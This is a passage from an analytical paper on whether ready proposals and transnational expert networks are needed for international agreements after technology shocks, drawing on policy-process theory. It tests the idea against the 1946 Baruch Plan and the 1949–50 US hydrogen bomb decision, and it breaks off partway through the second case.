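# Ready proposals and expert networks as conditions for agreement after a technology shock

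## Why a shock alone may not produce an agreement

In international agreements on dangerous technology, governments promise to limit, share or report on something that each could otherwise pursue alone. The best-known agreements cover nuclear tests, chemical and biological weapons, and reactor accidents. Governments often turn to such agreements after a shock, which is a sudden event, such as a weapon test, an attack, an accident or a leap in capability, that makes a technology's danger or power plain to them. But shocks do not reliably produce agreements. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within about five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986. But about five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

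One explanation for why some shocks lead to agreements and others don't is that two other things must already exist. The first is a ready proposal, a plan for cooperation made before the shock that officials can put forward. The second is a transnational expert network, a group of experts from the rival states who meet repeatedly, believe one another and have their governments' attention. The shock then adds urgency to this earlier work.

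The main rival explanation is that agreement depends on politics, and that drafts and advisers appear once leaders want a deal. A list of treaties that had drafts is not enough to show which explanation is right, because every treaty had a draft at some point. Testing the explanations requires knowing whether the draft existed before the shock, whether the negotiators used it, and what happened after shocks for which nobody had prepared.

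### Problems, policies and politics

Political scientists have studied a similar pattern inside single countries for four decades. Their usual starting point is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he based on interviews with people who worked on US health care and transportation policy. Kingdon borrowed from the older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which people have favourite solutions and attach them to whatever problem comes up. Kingdon wrote that they do this for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or expanding an office, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*.

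*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises Kingdon's account of three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of these through indicators such as accident rates, feedback on existing programmes, and crises. The policy stream consists of the proposals. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and what elected officials believe the national mood to be.

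The policy stream moves slowly. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup, in which specialists suggest ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, revise them when other people object, and try again. Most of the ideas fail. He called this process "softening up" and said it takes years. The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation based on theories of the policy process* lists technical feasibility, reasonable cost, public appeal and a fit with decision-makers' values as features that surviving ideas tend to have.

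A policy window is a short period in which the three streams coincide: officials recognise a problem, a workable solution exists, and the politics are favourable. Someone still has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur. He described entrepreneurs who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

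The argument for having a solution ready first is that attention arrives suddenly and soon leaves, while a serious design takes years. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that once officials have turned to a problem, it is too late to start on a new solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them.

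If that is the reason, it may not apply to every case. A simple agreement, such as a duty to warn neighbours about an accident, might take weeks to draft and need little preparation. A long crisis might also leave enough time to develop a proposal from scratch. DeLeo and her co-authors study such a crisis. They argue that COVID-19 was less sudden than the events the theory is meant to explain, and that its harms unfolded over a long period.

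Not all readers of Kingdon treat a ready solution as essential. In the Global Family Research Project's looser version, at least two of the three elements must come together when a window opens, so a recognised problem and willing politicians would be enough to begin with, and the proposal could follow.

### Attention without change

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes an issue forward. Kingdon coined the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland gave it a strict definition in 1997. Under his definition, a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated on a definable area or community. A weapon test that injures nobody can meet this definition because possible future harm is enough. "Shock"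 is a slightly wider term because it also covers an intelligence report that only ministers have read, which might alarm them just as much.

An event is called a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much it will focus attention. Birkland writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper that revises his earlier theory, that one can judge this only afterwards, and that in his own work he looked for effects in the following two years. If researchers who study treaties count an event as a shock because an agreement followed it, shocks will seem to produce agreements. To avoid this, they have to choose events by their suddenness and danger before looking at the aftermath.

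In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. His 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilise. But an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" only for the point at which one of several competing ideas is selected and becomes formal policy. Many disasters bring a burst of news coverage without any policy coming close to adoption.

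American school shootings are the standard example. They repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, and DeLeo and colleagues think this is partly because, on bitterly contested subjects, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They contrast this with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Legislators had been arguing about oil spills for years, so many proposals already existed when the tanker ran aground. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change at all, and that experience has to build up over several events.

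Birkland has moved towards a more conditional view, stressing that no event guarantees change and that events need what Kingdon called an accompaniment, meaning ideas that people already hold. His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many if not most of the provisions of the USA Patriot Act, which widened the powers of American police and intelligence agencies, for years before the attacks. Congress passed the act more than a year before the government set up a commission to investigate them.

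In another of his examples, people could use the same accident to argue for or against nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and the nuclear industry was able to present it to Congress as proof that layered safety systems work.

All of this evidence is domestic, and most of it is American. Birkland's early models measured how much attention an event drew but, as he acknowledges, left out what people were saying about it. So the research gives good reason to doubt that shocks produce policy on their own, but it cannot show how two hostile governments bargain.

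The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known short statement of the idea in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) quotes the passage in full. Friedman added that people like him should keep alternatives alive until they could be adopted. He had reforms of his own to promote, and his maxim proves nothing by itself, but it distinguishes the crisis, which explains why change happens, from the available ideas, which explain what the change is.

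The maxim applies to plans for arming as much as to plans for restraint. A design for a larger weapon can be as ready as a draft treaty, and it often already has a laboratory and a budget. A fair test therefore has to record which plans of both kinds were ready at the time of the shock.

### Experts as the second condition

Why add a network of experts, if a good proposal exists? The theory behind this comes from international relations. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

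1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem;
3. standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
4. a policy aim, in the form of practices directed at a common set of problems.

The second and third items distinguish an epistemic community from a lobby. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. The shared values distinguish it from a profession, whose members may agree about causes and methods without holding the same moral commitments. Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, for example, but Keynesian economists might be.

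Haas's mechanism starts with uncertainty, because a government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know its own interests, let alone how to pursue them. It often takes a crisis or shock to make leaders break with habit and consult experts. The experts can then frame the problem, for instance by treating nuclear tests as a source of fallout when generals have treated them as a measure of strength. They can help a government define its interests by showing who would gain and lose from a given step. They can propose policies or rule some out as unworkable. They can also identify salient points for bargaining, such as a number or a boundary on which negotiators can settle without either side appearing to give way.

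The evidence for these routes is uneven. According to Haas, four studies in the special issue (on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer) found that experts framed the issue at the start and so influenced the later negotiations. He says that only the whaling and ozone studies also traced the experts' part in identifying specific policies. Another contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and concluded that experts could agree only in areas removed from active politics. His finding weakens the case for expecting experts to settle a dispute over weapons.

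Haas also acknowledges that the influence of experts remains "conditioned and bounded" by the distribution of power. Where scientists split into camps, governments have tended to decide on political grounds. His contributors disagree about why leaders listen to experts. Some assume that officials who need information will defer to whoever can credibly supply it, while others assume that leaders defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. If the second group is right, a busy network before a treaty may be a result of political will rather than an independent cause of the treaty. Haas also says that he is studying the experts' influence, whether or not their advice is correct.

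In Haas's theory, an epistemic community can be purely national. It can persuade its own government, which then persuades others, and Haas mentions separate American and Soviet communities in Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control. He does expect a transnational community to have a more sustained and intense influence. The claim about shocks adds the requirement that experts know and trust one another across the divide, so historical evidence could support Haas's theory and still refute that requirement.

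Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves. A scientific finding that reaches the newspapers can alarm the public and put pressure on ministers, in which case the shock is hardly separate from the expert network.

### Two governments, two windows

Cairney and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon based his model on federal policymaking in the United States. Scholars have since applied it elsewhere, including in a 2023 study by Annemieke van den Dool, listed by the International Public Policy Association, on the infeasibility of a national ban on live poultry sales in China. Applying the model to China and the United States together is a bigger step than applying it to China alone, because an agreement between rivals needs a policy window to be open in both capitals at once.

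Suppose that each of two governments is open to a deal in one year out of five, independently of the other. Both will then be open in the same year only once every twenty-five years, on average. A shock that alarms both governments at the same time makes this overlap much more likely, which is a reason to expect agreements to cluster after shocks. A proposal or expert network that outlasts one government's openness to a deal helps in a different way, because it will still be available when the second government becomes open to one.

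The same event can create opportunities for different policies. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) describes Kingdon's framework as a theory for situations in which people can think about one problem in more than one way. For example, a government may see a rival's weapon test as a reason to negotiate because the competition has become too dangerous, or as a reason to arm because it has fallen behind. The rival may feel more secure after the test and see no reason to negotiate. A government that expects the other side to arm also has a reason to arm first, and the other side will notice that incentive.

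Some policy windows have led to the use of force. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024) cite how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the climate after September 11 to argue that Saddam Hussein was linked to al-Qaeda, and so to make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. By Kingdon's standards this was skilful policy entrepreneurship, because they saw their chance to join a problem, an available solution and favourable politics.

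Rival states also have no common legislature to set rules for them or court to punish cheating, as a domestic reformer would. Each state must be able to check that the other is complying, so a proposal between rivals needs a means of verification. Each will also ask who wrote the proposal, because a plan that looks complete to one government can look like a trap to the other.

### What would refute the claim

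The phrase "only when" makes this a claim that a ready proposal is *necessary*, meaning that without one, a shock never leads to an agreement. It would be a different and much bolder claim to say that a ready proposal is *sufficient*, meaning that a shock with one always leads to an agreement. The four possible outcomes of a shock bear on these two claims differently.

| After a shock | Agreement | No agreement |
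|---|---|---|
| Proposal ready | Fits both claims | Refutes sufficiency |
| No proposal ready | Refutes necessity | Fits both claims |

One clear case in the lower left cell, an agreement for which nobody had prepared a proposal, would refute the claim that ready proposals are necessary. Failed proposals, however many there are, count only against the claim that ready proposals are sufficient. The same table works for expert networks, with "network in place" in the left-hand column. If a shock occurs with both a proposal and a network already in place and no agreement follows, then the two are not sufficient together.

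The two cells that fit both claims are weaker evidence than they appear. If no proposal exists when a shock occurs and no agreement follows, hostile politics could explain both facts. If a proposal exists and an agreement follows, perhaps the governments already wanted a deal and funded the proposal for that reason. Testing whether the proposal mattered requires checking whether its provisions appear in the treaty and who brought them to the negotiators.

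A more modest version of the claim is that a ready proposal makes agreement more likely, without being strictly necessary or sufficient for it. This version may well be the most plausible, but it is also the hardest to test on a handful of famous cases. A few cases can refute the claim that agreement never happens without a proposal, or that it always happens with one, but they can hardly measure how much a proposal changes the probability of agreement.

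### How ready is ready?

A defender of the claim could rescue it from almost anything by stretching the word "ready". Somebody somewhere has always had the idea before the shock, so every agreement had a proposal. And every failed proposal had some gap in it, so it was never truly ready. The remedy is to fix degrees of readiness beforehand and to grade each proposal as it stood on the eve of the shock. Four degrees are enough, and a ban on underground nuclear tests can illustrate them all:

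1. **An idea.** A prime minister says in a speech that both sides should stop testing.
2. **A worked-out design.** Scientists publish a plan that gives the number of seismic stations, their locations, and the procedure after a suspicious tremor.
3. **A text in treaty language.** Lawyers turn the plan into articles, with definitions, duties and a clause on withdrawal.
4. **A text whose verification has been tried out.** Technicians from both sides run some of the stations for a year and check the readings against explosions of known size.

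Each step in readiness leaves officials with one less task in the period after a shock. A design spares them the engineering, and a text spares them much of the drafting. A trial answers the objection that cheating would go undetected, which drafting cannot do. The claim requires at least a design, because officials who have only an idea must still invent the plan. More readiness is not always better, because a finished text gives opponents something definite to attack, and the side that had no hand in writing it may want to start again.

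An expert network needs a similar check, because contact between scientists from two countries is little evidence of what they could achieve. Its members need to trust each other and have access to decision-makers. For example, an American scientist shows trust if he accepts that a Soviet seismologist's record of a tremor is genuine. He has access if the president's science adviser asks for his account within the week and acts on it.

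An expert network needs both trust among its members and access to their governments, and it can have one without the other. Old friends from a scientific society may trust each other fully but have no one in either government who reads their work. Delegates under instructions have access, but their counterparts may not believe them. Unofficial talks between non-officials of rival states, known as Track II, are one attempt to get both, and Track 1.5 talks add officials who attend in a private capacity. Haas attributes experts' access to their training, their prestige and their reputation in a field that decision-makers value. Each government grants this standing to its own experts, so a network needs access in each capital separately. If only one government listens to it, the network cannot create an opening for agreement in the other.

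## The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented it on 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He had started from the most detailed design for controlling the bomb yet written in the United States, but the negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

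### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem of international control more than a year before the first atomic test. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. Bohr predicted an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He gave no specifics about inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing weapons.

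Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime science for the US government, gave a similar warning in September 1944. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. Their only concrete suggestion was a free flow of scientific information, with inspections by an international organisation. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. The Franck report asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

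Just before the shock, international control was still only an idea, the first degree of readiness. The shock came on 6 and 9 August 1945, when American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb that month, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Diplomats moved quickly too. The American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control in November, Stalin agreed to a UN commission in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. Bush had meanwhile sketched a staged plan that ended with the United States giving up its atomic weapons, and the State Department took a modified version to Moscow. But relations with the Soviet Union worsened while the Americans were still designing their proposal. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet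 spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired them. The other four were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), appeared in March and is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

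They first considered the obvious scheme, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would fail. A uranium mine or a reactor is much the same whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to establish the owner's intentions. A single plant for separating the explosive isotope of uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science and eventually be unable to recognise a new kind of bomb factory.

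The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Governments would lose the legal right to do any of this, so any uranium mine that inspectors found outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Such control was manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists expected to find rich deposits in only a limited number of places.

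Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning these into a weapon. Everything else counted as safe and could stay in national or private hands, some of it under licence. Safe activities included the use of radioactive tracers in medicine, small research reactors and certain power reactors. They expected this division to change as knowledge grew, and made the Authority responsible for revising it.

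The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also considered the risk that a country would seize the Atomic Development Authority's plants on its territory. A UN guard could offer only token resistance, so the report proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A seizure would then warn all the other nations, and they would have similar plants within their own borders.

This was a worked-out design, the second degree of readiness. The consultants called it "a place to begin" and left the charter, the finances and the location of the plants to negotiation. Nobody had tested any of the verification methods.

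The consultants first met on 23 January and dated their report 16 March, just over seven weeks later and before the UN commission had held a meeting. This fits badly with Cairney's argument that it is too late to start on a solution once officials have turned to the problem. But the consultants had a head start, because two of the five had worked on the bomb during the war, and a technical committee of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built it, had already studied inspection.

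### The error about denaturing

Letting countries run their own power reactors required giving them fuel they could not easily use in a bomb. The consultants relied on "denaturing", in which the Authority would mix the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, spoiling it for weapons but leaving it usable as fuel. Because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, a country could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one large reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. On this basis, about half of all atomic power could be open to national or private operators.

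Some of the public thought denaturing was a complete safeguard, and the government had to correct them. On 9 April the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, who had both worked on the original report (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The scientists wrote that building a plant to remove the additive, and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs, would probably take one to three years. If a country already had such a plant, the delay would be only months. With some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

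The consultants overstated the protection for plutonium when they wrote that denatured material would be unusable by any known method until somebody removed the additive. Plutonium's additive, the heavier isotope plutonium-240, tends to start the chain reaction too early and so weakens the explosion, but a competent designer can still make a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the difficulty when they call denaturing technically impossible, because uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium cannot explode, and reactors can still use it as fuel.

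The mistake about denaturing weakened a peripheral part of the plan. If denatured plutonium was dangerous after all, nations could run fewer reactors themselves, and the Authority would have to run more. The argument against relying on inspectors alone did not depend on denaturing.

### What Baruch changed, and what Gromyko offered

Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions. Comparing his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), with the March report shows four differences, and they are not equally large:

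1. **Punishment.** The consultants had said little about what should follow a violation. Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance, and said there must be no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union could otherwise have blocked any punishment in the Security Council, as could the other four permanent members.
2. **Stages.** Baruch wanted the charter to fix the stages, or at least the means of moving from one to the next. Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet raw materials among his changes, because it would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much. But the consultants had also put control of raw materials first.
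3. **American weapons.** Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs once the control system was operating and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had already written that production could continue at first, and had left the stopping date to the American government.
4. **Ownership.** The consultants wanted the Authority to do all uranium mining itself. Baruch left the form of control over each type of deposit open, which gave private companies more room.

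Only the clause on punishment was a clear break with the March report.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by reading out a different proposal, a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. The UN catalogue lists it as a three-page document, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, each country would have six months to pass its own laws punishing violators. Gromyko left the policing of production and any sanctions for a committee to work out.

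| | Acheson–Lilienthal report (March) | Baruch (14 June) | Gromyko (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Control of raw materials | Control of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Production stops at a date the US decides | Production stops once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
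| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties, no veto | National laws, veto kept |

The Soviet proposal was more advanced in form than Baruch's. It was written in treaty language, the third degree of readiness, while Baruch called his own plan "an outline". But the Soviet text left out the hard part, a means of verification, so it had settled much less of the substance.

The other delegates mostly sided with Baruch. The cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) records that Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support. The Canadian delegate backed Baruch on the veto but suggested leaving procedure aside until members had agreed on other matters.

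### The scientific and technical committee

With the two plans so far apart, the commission asked its Scientific and Technical Committee a narrower question, whether effective control was technically possible. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers chaired the committee, whose members included Soviet and Polish scientists. In September 1946 the committee reported unanimously that it had found no basis in the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control was not technologically feasible. It did not address whether control was politically feasible or recommend a particular system.

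The committee could agree on little more than a double negative. Even so, scientists from both blocs had accepted the same standards of evidence and reached the same answer, which is much of what Haas means by an epistemic community. But they had no shared policy aim, and each served on a government's delegation.

At least one Soviet scientist could reach the leadership. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, the security chief who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained of the delegation's "passive defense" and warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection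 bodies. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, presumes the timing was no coincidence. But Molotov had told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on control, so the new wording may have been only a better defence against that criticism.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. In the last days of December the commission adopted a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway and a news report from that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* place it in the commission. Abstentions could not block the report there, but the proposals then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI, an information office of the US Energy Department, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token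 debate continued into 1948. The next American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed a much smaller scheme, Atoms for Peace, in 1953.

### Scientists without counterparts

American scientists were unusually well organised, and by the end of 1945 they had formed several groups to campaign for international control. Their new fame gave them a hearing in the press and in government. Most of those who had worked on the bomb supported the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer had helped to write.

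Western scientists had no Soviet counterparts they could talk to. Soviet physicists worked in secrecy under Beria, and could not form a group of their own or write freely to colleagues abroad. Soviet intelligence did approach Bohr, who had wanted scientists to prepare the way for an agreement, in 1945. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) describes this contact as an espionage approach, on which Beria reported to Stalin. Such an episode gave Western governments a reason to distrust contacts of this kind.

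The UN committee brought scientists from the two sides together for a few months. Each delegation had some access to its own government, as Skobeltsyn's letter shows. But the members had little basis for trusting each other, since they had not worked together on the problem before and had no way to meet without their governments. The Pugwash conferences, which gave scientists from both blocs a regular meeting place, began only in 1957.

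### Three explanations for the failure

Baruch bears some of the blame for the plan's failure. His demand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an objection it could defend in public, that the plan violated the UN Charter. The demand gained the United States little because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction if the system broke down would have been a threat of war, and no voting rule could change that. If these terms caused the plan to fail, a ready proposal does help, but the people who drafted it have to keep control of it until negotiations begin.

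The March report probably would not have done better as it stood. It too would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and reactors, and let the United States keep making bombs while those managers took over. Gromyko wanted American disarmament within three months, and the details of control settled afterward. Dropping the clause on the veto would not have resolved that disagreement.

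Soviet records suggest a deeper obstacle, Stalin's commitment to building his own bomb. He had started his crash programme in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer, and there is no sign that he considered stopping it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The recollection is late and comes from a lifelong defender of Soviet policy, but the programme's start date supports it. If Gromyko was right, no American plan could have produced an agreement in 1946, however it was designed and however early it was ready. That favours the rival explanation that agreement depends on politics. A proposal could at most have affected what the Soviet Union said in public, and the American one may have done so when Stalin endorsed inspection.

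Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it would not surrender the bomb without controls it considered adequate. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks by mid-1946 and continued them for propaganda. Baruch's stages would have let the United States withdraw early without losing much. The American proposal was ready, but it favoured the side with the monopoly, and the Soviet government had reason to see it as a trap. If this explanation is right, a proposal written by one side may not help much, even if it is technically sound. A joint draft by experts from both sides might have fared better, but in 1946 no network existed that could have written one.

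Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The case is therefore limited evidence on whether a proposal makes agreement more likely, because hostile politics could have hidden any benefit. Whether it counts against the stricter claims, that a proposal is necessary or sufficient for agreement, depends on the date at which one assesses the proposal. On the eve of Hiroshima only an idea existed, so the case counts against neither claim. By June 1946 a worked-out design existed, and its failure shows that a design is not sufficient even when scientists from both sides agree that control is feasible. The case does not test whether a proposal and a trusted network would be sufficient together, because the network was missing.

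## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

The Baruch Plan was still official American policy when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later, and President Truman told the public about the test on 23 September. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, which might release a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. In the five months between the Soviet test and this announcement, neither government asked the other whether both could refrain from building the weapon.

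### The campaign for the Super

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the Soviet test shocked politicians and the military, although physicists had repeatedly predicted a Soviet bomb within about five years of Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme. On 5 October one of its members, Lewis Strauss, asked for an effort on the hydrogen bomb comparable to the wartime effort on the atomic bomb. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller campaigned for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

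Their plan was technically far from ready. The hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", was supposed to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but nobody knew how to make it work. Between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists had worked on it, for about eleven months in all. But the Super already had a laboratory and an agency with money, and its advocates were lobbying throughout Washington.

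The Americans knew very little about the Soviet programme, and there was no transnational expert network, let alone one with trust and access. Lawrence and Alvarez warned McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead, partly because Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project at the end of 1945 after clashing with Beria. A group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and American scientists had no contact with it. John Manley, the associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told his staff that their ignorance of Soviet efforts was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable for them.

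### The advisers' report

The AEC put the question to its scientific advisers, who met in Washington on 29 and 30 October with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chair. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to expand the production of bomb material, and it wanted more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. But none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super.

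Part of their objection was technical. They thought that an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They also objected that the weapon would mainly kill civilians. Designers could always add more deuterium, so its power was limited only by the difficulty of delivering it.

The military gain was also smaller than the energy release suggested. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, calculated in December that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area, because the area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. He estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do the job of one Super against any realistic target, and that the materials for one Super could make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super was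 only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. McMahon used a similar comparison to attack the moral argument, asking Truman what the ethical difference was between one Super and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same 1,000 square miles.

The committee disagreed about how the United States should renounce the weapon. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that called for an unconditional commitment never to produce it. They said that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb, and that the existing stockpile of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet one. They also hoped that renouncing the weapon would limit war "by example".

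In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build it. The pledge could work without inspectors, because no country could be sure of its design until it tested one. Other countries would very probably detect the test, since American aircraft had just detected a much smaller explosion. If another country built or used the weapon anyway, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs.

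This was a new idea. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, Fermi had argued only the day before that the country must explore the weapon, and Rabi had opposed Conant. It also had gaps:

- The pledge covered development, but detection would catch only a test. A country could do years of secret work first and break the pledge when it was nearly finished.
- The committee itself supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its blast. A treaty would have had to say where boosting stopped and the forbidden weapon began.
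- The Soviet Union would have needed its own way to detect an American test in the Pacific. Fermi and Rabi did not discuss this.

Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, wrote to Truman on 9 November that renouncing the weapon without inspection was foolish because the Soviets could not be trusted. This objection was stronger against the majority's plan than against the pledge, which relied on detection as well as trust, but no official compared the two proposals.

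### Acheson's pause and Kennan's memorandum

Four days after the advisers reported, Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed "a two-year vacation" from the super-bomb, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949). The pause would start a series of agreements on atomic bombs, conventional forces, Germany and Japan. Each side might post four observers in the other's country. He would drop inspection if it caused too much trouble, on the theory that the Soviet Union could not develop the weapon in two years anyway. He ended by saying that the best course was perhaps a moratorium of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary".

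At the same meeting Adrian Fisher, the department's legal adviser, warned that "the ghost" of the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans would haunt any new American proposal. That autumn Oppenheimer similarly told George Kennan, director of the Policy Planning Staff, that a plan less strict than the existing one would provoke too much dissent to get through the government in time. The 1946 proposal was therefore an obstacle to a simpler one, because it had set the standard for what counted as safe control. A ready proposal can do harm if officials keep defending it after it has stopped being useful.

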